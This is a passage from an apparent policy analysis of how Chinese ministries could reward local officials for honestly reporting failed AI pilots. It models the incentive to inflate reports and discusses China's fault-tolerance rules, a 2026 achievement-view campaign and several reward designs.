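The basic condition for inflating a report assumed that an honest report of failure leaves a career where it was. Suppose that it brings a reward r instead. An official who thinks only of career then inflates the report when

(1 − q)B − qP > r,

where B is the gain from a reported success, P the penalty for being caught and q the chance of discovery. This is the same as

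q < (B − r)/(B + P).

With B = 10, P = 40 and r = 4, checks need to catch only 12% of inflated reports, compared with 20% without the reward. To get the same result by punishment alone, superiors would have to raise the penalty from 40 to about 73. A negative r stands for punishing honest failure, and a promise that officials only half believe is worth half as much:

| What an honest report of failure brings | r | Share of inflated reports that checks must catch |
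|---|---|---|
| Punishment for missing the pilot's targets | −10 | 40% |
| Protection from that punishment, half believed | −5 | 30% |
| Protection, fully believed | 0 | 20% |
| A reward of 4, half believed | 2 | 16% |
| A reward of 4, fully believed | 4 | 12% |

The figures are invented, but the order of the rows does not depend on them. In this example, ending the punishment of honest failure encourages honest reporting more than adding a reward does, because the punishment is larger than the reward.

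A reward cannot replace checks. If a city can leave out a failed comparison without risk, the official will not report it unless r is as large as B. The ministry therefore also has to ask every city directly about failures.

### China's fault-tolerance rules

China has tried to reduce the fear of failure with fault tolerance (*rongcuo jiucuo*), rules that spare officials punishment for honest mistakes made in reform. Their basis is the "three distinctions" that Xi Jinping set out in January 2016. Superiors should distinguish:

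- mistakes that officials make in trying out reforms because they lack experience, from knowing violations of discipline or law;
- mistakes in exploratory trials that higher levels have not clearly restricted, from carrying on after higher levels have forbidden something;
- unintended errors made in promoting development, from violations for private gain.

In 2018 the Party's General Office told those judging an official's mistake to consider motive, objective conditions, procedure, seriousness, consequences and efforts to recover any loss. Local authorities have since written their own rules and lists of situations in which investigators may reduce or waive punishment.

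An AI pilot fits the first two distinctions well. If a city follows the proper procedure, buys a fraud-detection model that turns out to be useless and reports this, its officials have a good case for leniency. But they have to make that case to investigators afterwards, and they must describe the result as a mistake. An official who ran a sound trial of a bad measure has done what a pilot is for and made no mistake, but the rules have no category for this.

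A case from Guangzhou shows how the rules work. Lin Zexin worked for a state-owned investment group in the city's development zone during the technology investment boom of 2021, and had transferred some funds earlier than allowed. According to *少了担心焦虑 多了实干底气* (People's Daily, 2026), Lin was too worried to sleep until the discipline inspectors of Huangpu district applied fault tolerance and reduced the liability. The newspaper presented the case as a success in August 2026, though Lin received only a lighter penalty and no reward.

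Direct evidence on whether officials trust these rules is hard to find, but the state press suggests that many still do not, ten years after the three distinctions. *为担当者担当、为负责者负责、为干事者撑腰* (Economic Daily, 2026), a November commentary, urges officials to give up the attitude that people who wash dishes may break a bowl while people who never wash them never will. In December, *加强干部管理监督* (People's Daily, 2026) again assured officials that strict supervision was not meant to stop them from acting, and acknowledged that some still avoid responsibility. Caution may have other causes, such as laziness or a lack of money, but officials would need fewer reminders of this protection if they fully trusted it.

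The fault-tolerance rules had a small place in the Party's main campaign on this subject, a study campaign on the "correct view of political achievement" that began in February 2026 and was aimed mainly at leaders of county rank and above. According to Xinhua's *创造经得起实践、人民、历史检验的实绩* (2026), the central authorities compiled 9 good examples and 37 bad ones for officials to study, and the provinces added 958 good and 1,981 bad. Meng Xiangfu and He Zhaoyu's long review of the results, *始终以正确政绩观担当作为、履职尽责* (2026), describes public warnings, new decision procedures and better services, but does not mention fault tolerance.

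Some of the campaign's new rules could still bring failures to light. In Hebei, 12 departing city leaders and 211 departing county leaders handed over their work under a procedure that requires them to disclose risks and hidden dangers to their successors. The record goes into the leader's personnel file. In Zhongwei, in Ningxia, departing leaders promise in front of discipline, personnel and audit officials that what they hand over is true, accurate and complete. If these lists include pilots, a leader who hid a failure would have to put a false statement on file just before handing over to a successor with good reason to look for it. That would make officials who expect to leave before a problem appears more likely to be caught.

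The campaign also praised how one hospital in Baotou chose a "smart hospital" system costing over 16 million yuan (about $2.3 million). Its Party committee asked clinical staff what they needed, and experts reviewed the plan. The city's health commission approved the project beforehand and made spot checks during construction. These steps could have prevented the wasteful purchase at the traditional medicine publisher. But the evidence that the hospital's system worked is that more and more patients "feel the convenience", and the new procedure did not require the hospital to find out whether the system had helped.

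After the campaign, the Central Committee adopted a decision on Party discipline at its Fifth Plenum that calls for better ways to encourage and protect officials who take responsibility. According to the Economic Daily commentary, promotion should depend mainly on what officials have done, how much, and whether the organisation and the public approve. A useful negative finding could count under this standard, but a superior who had backed the pilot would probably not approve of it. The decision also calls for officials with "outstanding" results.

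None of these central rules rewards an official for a negative finding. Fault tolerance can raise r in the reporting condition from a negative number to zero, which is a large improvement if officials believe it, but making r positive would require something beyond these rules.

### What a ministry could reward

Superiors could score officials on the quality of their evidence, regardless of the result. Laiwu's score sheet for township leaders, for example, gave 40 points for "reform and innovation". The district could divide those points equally among writing down the criterion for success beforehand, using a comparison group, letting an outsider draw the sample, and publishing everything on time. A township that did all four would earn 40 points even if it found its AI service useless, while one that announced a success without a comparison group might earn 10. Assessors could award most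 of the points before the results arrive, much as some scientific journals accept studies based on their design before the results are known.

Townships would soon learn to collect the points, perhaps by testing something that obviously works or writing a criterion that nobody could fail. An assessor would therefore have to judge whether the question was worth asking, which is harder to standardise than counting new firms. Even so, evidence would be worth 40 points, compared with 200 for construction projects and investment.

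A ministry could also have someone other than the official running a pilot judge it. Levitt and Snyder explain that independent auditors are valuable because they have no part in the failure and so no reason to hide it. This advantage fades, because an auditor who discovers their own earlier oversight has a mistake to conceal, and a consultant who helps to change an organisation can no longer assess it neutrally. A ministry should therefore replace a pilot's judges from time to time. But the person running the pilot still knows the most about it, so the judge needs that person's cooperation, and somebody has to reward it.

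The third proposal is to credit a city whose failure stops a bad rule. The measure in the earlier example would have lost 420 nationally, so a city that exposed one like it would save the country far more than most new AI uses earn. That is a good argument for some credit, but superiors cannot reward the city in proportion to the saving. A reward that large would make failure more attractive than success, and nobody can be certain that the ministry would otherwise have adopted the rule.

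Credit should also depend on whether the city's evidence was good enough to change a reasonable person's mind, not on whether the ministry drops the measure. Otherwise, a city that correctly found a fault in a minister's favourite project would get nothing if the ministry kept it.

The ministry does not control mayors' promotions, but it can offer other things that local officials value. It already awards titles to successful pilots. It could give the same rank of title to cities that produced a decisive negative result, pay their costs in full and offer them first choice of a place in the next programme. These rewards would reach the staff who did the comparison as well as the mayor. But they would be weaker than a promotion, and a provincial committee might still hold the failure against the mayor.

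### Low effort, corruption and broken promises

The objection from economics is that officials will work less if they are rewarded for reporting failure. Suppose success earns an official a reward of 10, and extra work raises a pilot's chance of success from 50% to 70%, but the official will do it only for an expected gain of at least 1.5. With no reward for failure, the expected gain is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the official does the work. With a reward of 4 for failure, the gain is only 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, and the official doesn't. Lowering that reward to 2.5 makes the work just worthwhile again, but checks then have to catch 15% of inflated reports instead of 12% to deter inflation.

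This comparison overstates officials' incentive to work under the present system, because an official who expects to hide a failure has little reason to prevent one. If checks catch only 5% of inflated reports, a hidden failure is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5. A real success is worth only 2.5 more, so the extra work brings only 0.5. A reward for honesty, combined with checks strong enough to make it effective, would give officials more reason to work than the weak checks do now.

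The ministry can also refuse the reward to cities that neglected their pilots. Suppose an auditor identifies half of the neglected pilots from usage logs and staff records. An official who works hard can expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 − 1.5 = 6.7. One who does not can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so working hard is again the better choice, even with a reward of 4.

Rewards for "honest failure" could also go to corrupt officials. An official might buy a useless system from a friend's company, take a bribe, and then get credit for reporting that the system did not work. The ministry should therefore reward the trial's evidence but leave the purchase open to investigation. A high price alone does not prove corruption. The People's Daily feature *为担当者担当 向“不敢为”说不* (2026) describes a village in Hunan that signed a contract for 1 million yuan to drill a well, when a well normally costs 30,000 to 60,000.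 Discipline inspectors found that mining had severely lowered the groundwater there, which could explain a much higher cost. An AI system can also be expensive because of a bribe or because the city's records were disorganized, and an investigator needs some technical knowledge to tell which.

New leaders might also abuse the reward. A mayor who inherits a working pilot could call it a failure, blame the predecessor and take credit for candour. To guard against this, reports of failure would have to meet the same standard of evidence as reports of success and be checked by the same auditor.

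The hardest problem is that superiors may not keep their promise to reward officials who report failure. The ministry makes the promise, but a provincial committee decides the promotion perhaps two years later, when the people who made the promise may have moved on. This matters because, as Manso shows, a superior who can offer only short-term rewards has to pay more to get people to experiment, and sometimes cannot do it at all. Officials also watch what happens to others, and Zhang Yang complained that the two Fujian cities had rewarded places that reported false figures.

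A ministry can make its promise more credible by writing the reward into the notice that opens the pilot and giving it as soon as the auditor accepts the report. Money and titles work better than promotions because the ministry can award them before anyone changes jobs. It could also publish what happened to the careers of officials who reported failures, including those whose careers went badly. The study campaign's thousands of case examples show that the Party can collect and circulate such stories. A few stories of officials who won promotion after their negative findings stopped a national purchase would give others a reason to believe the promise.
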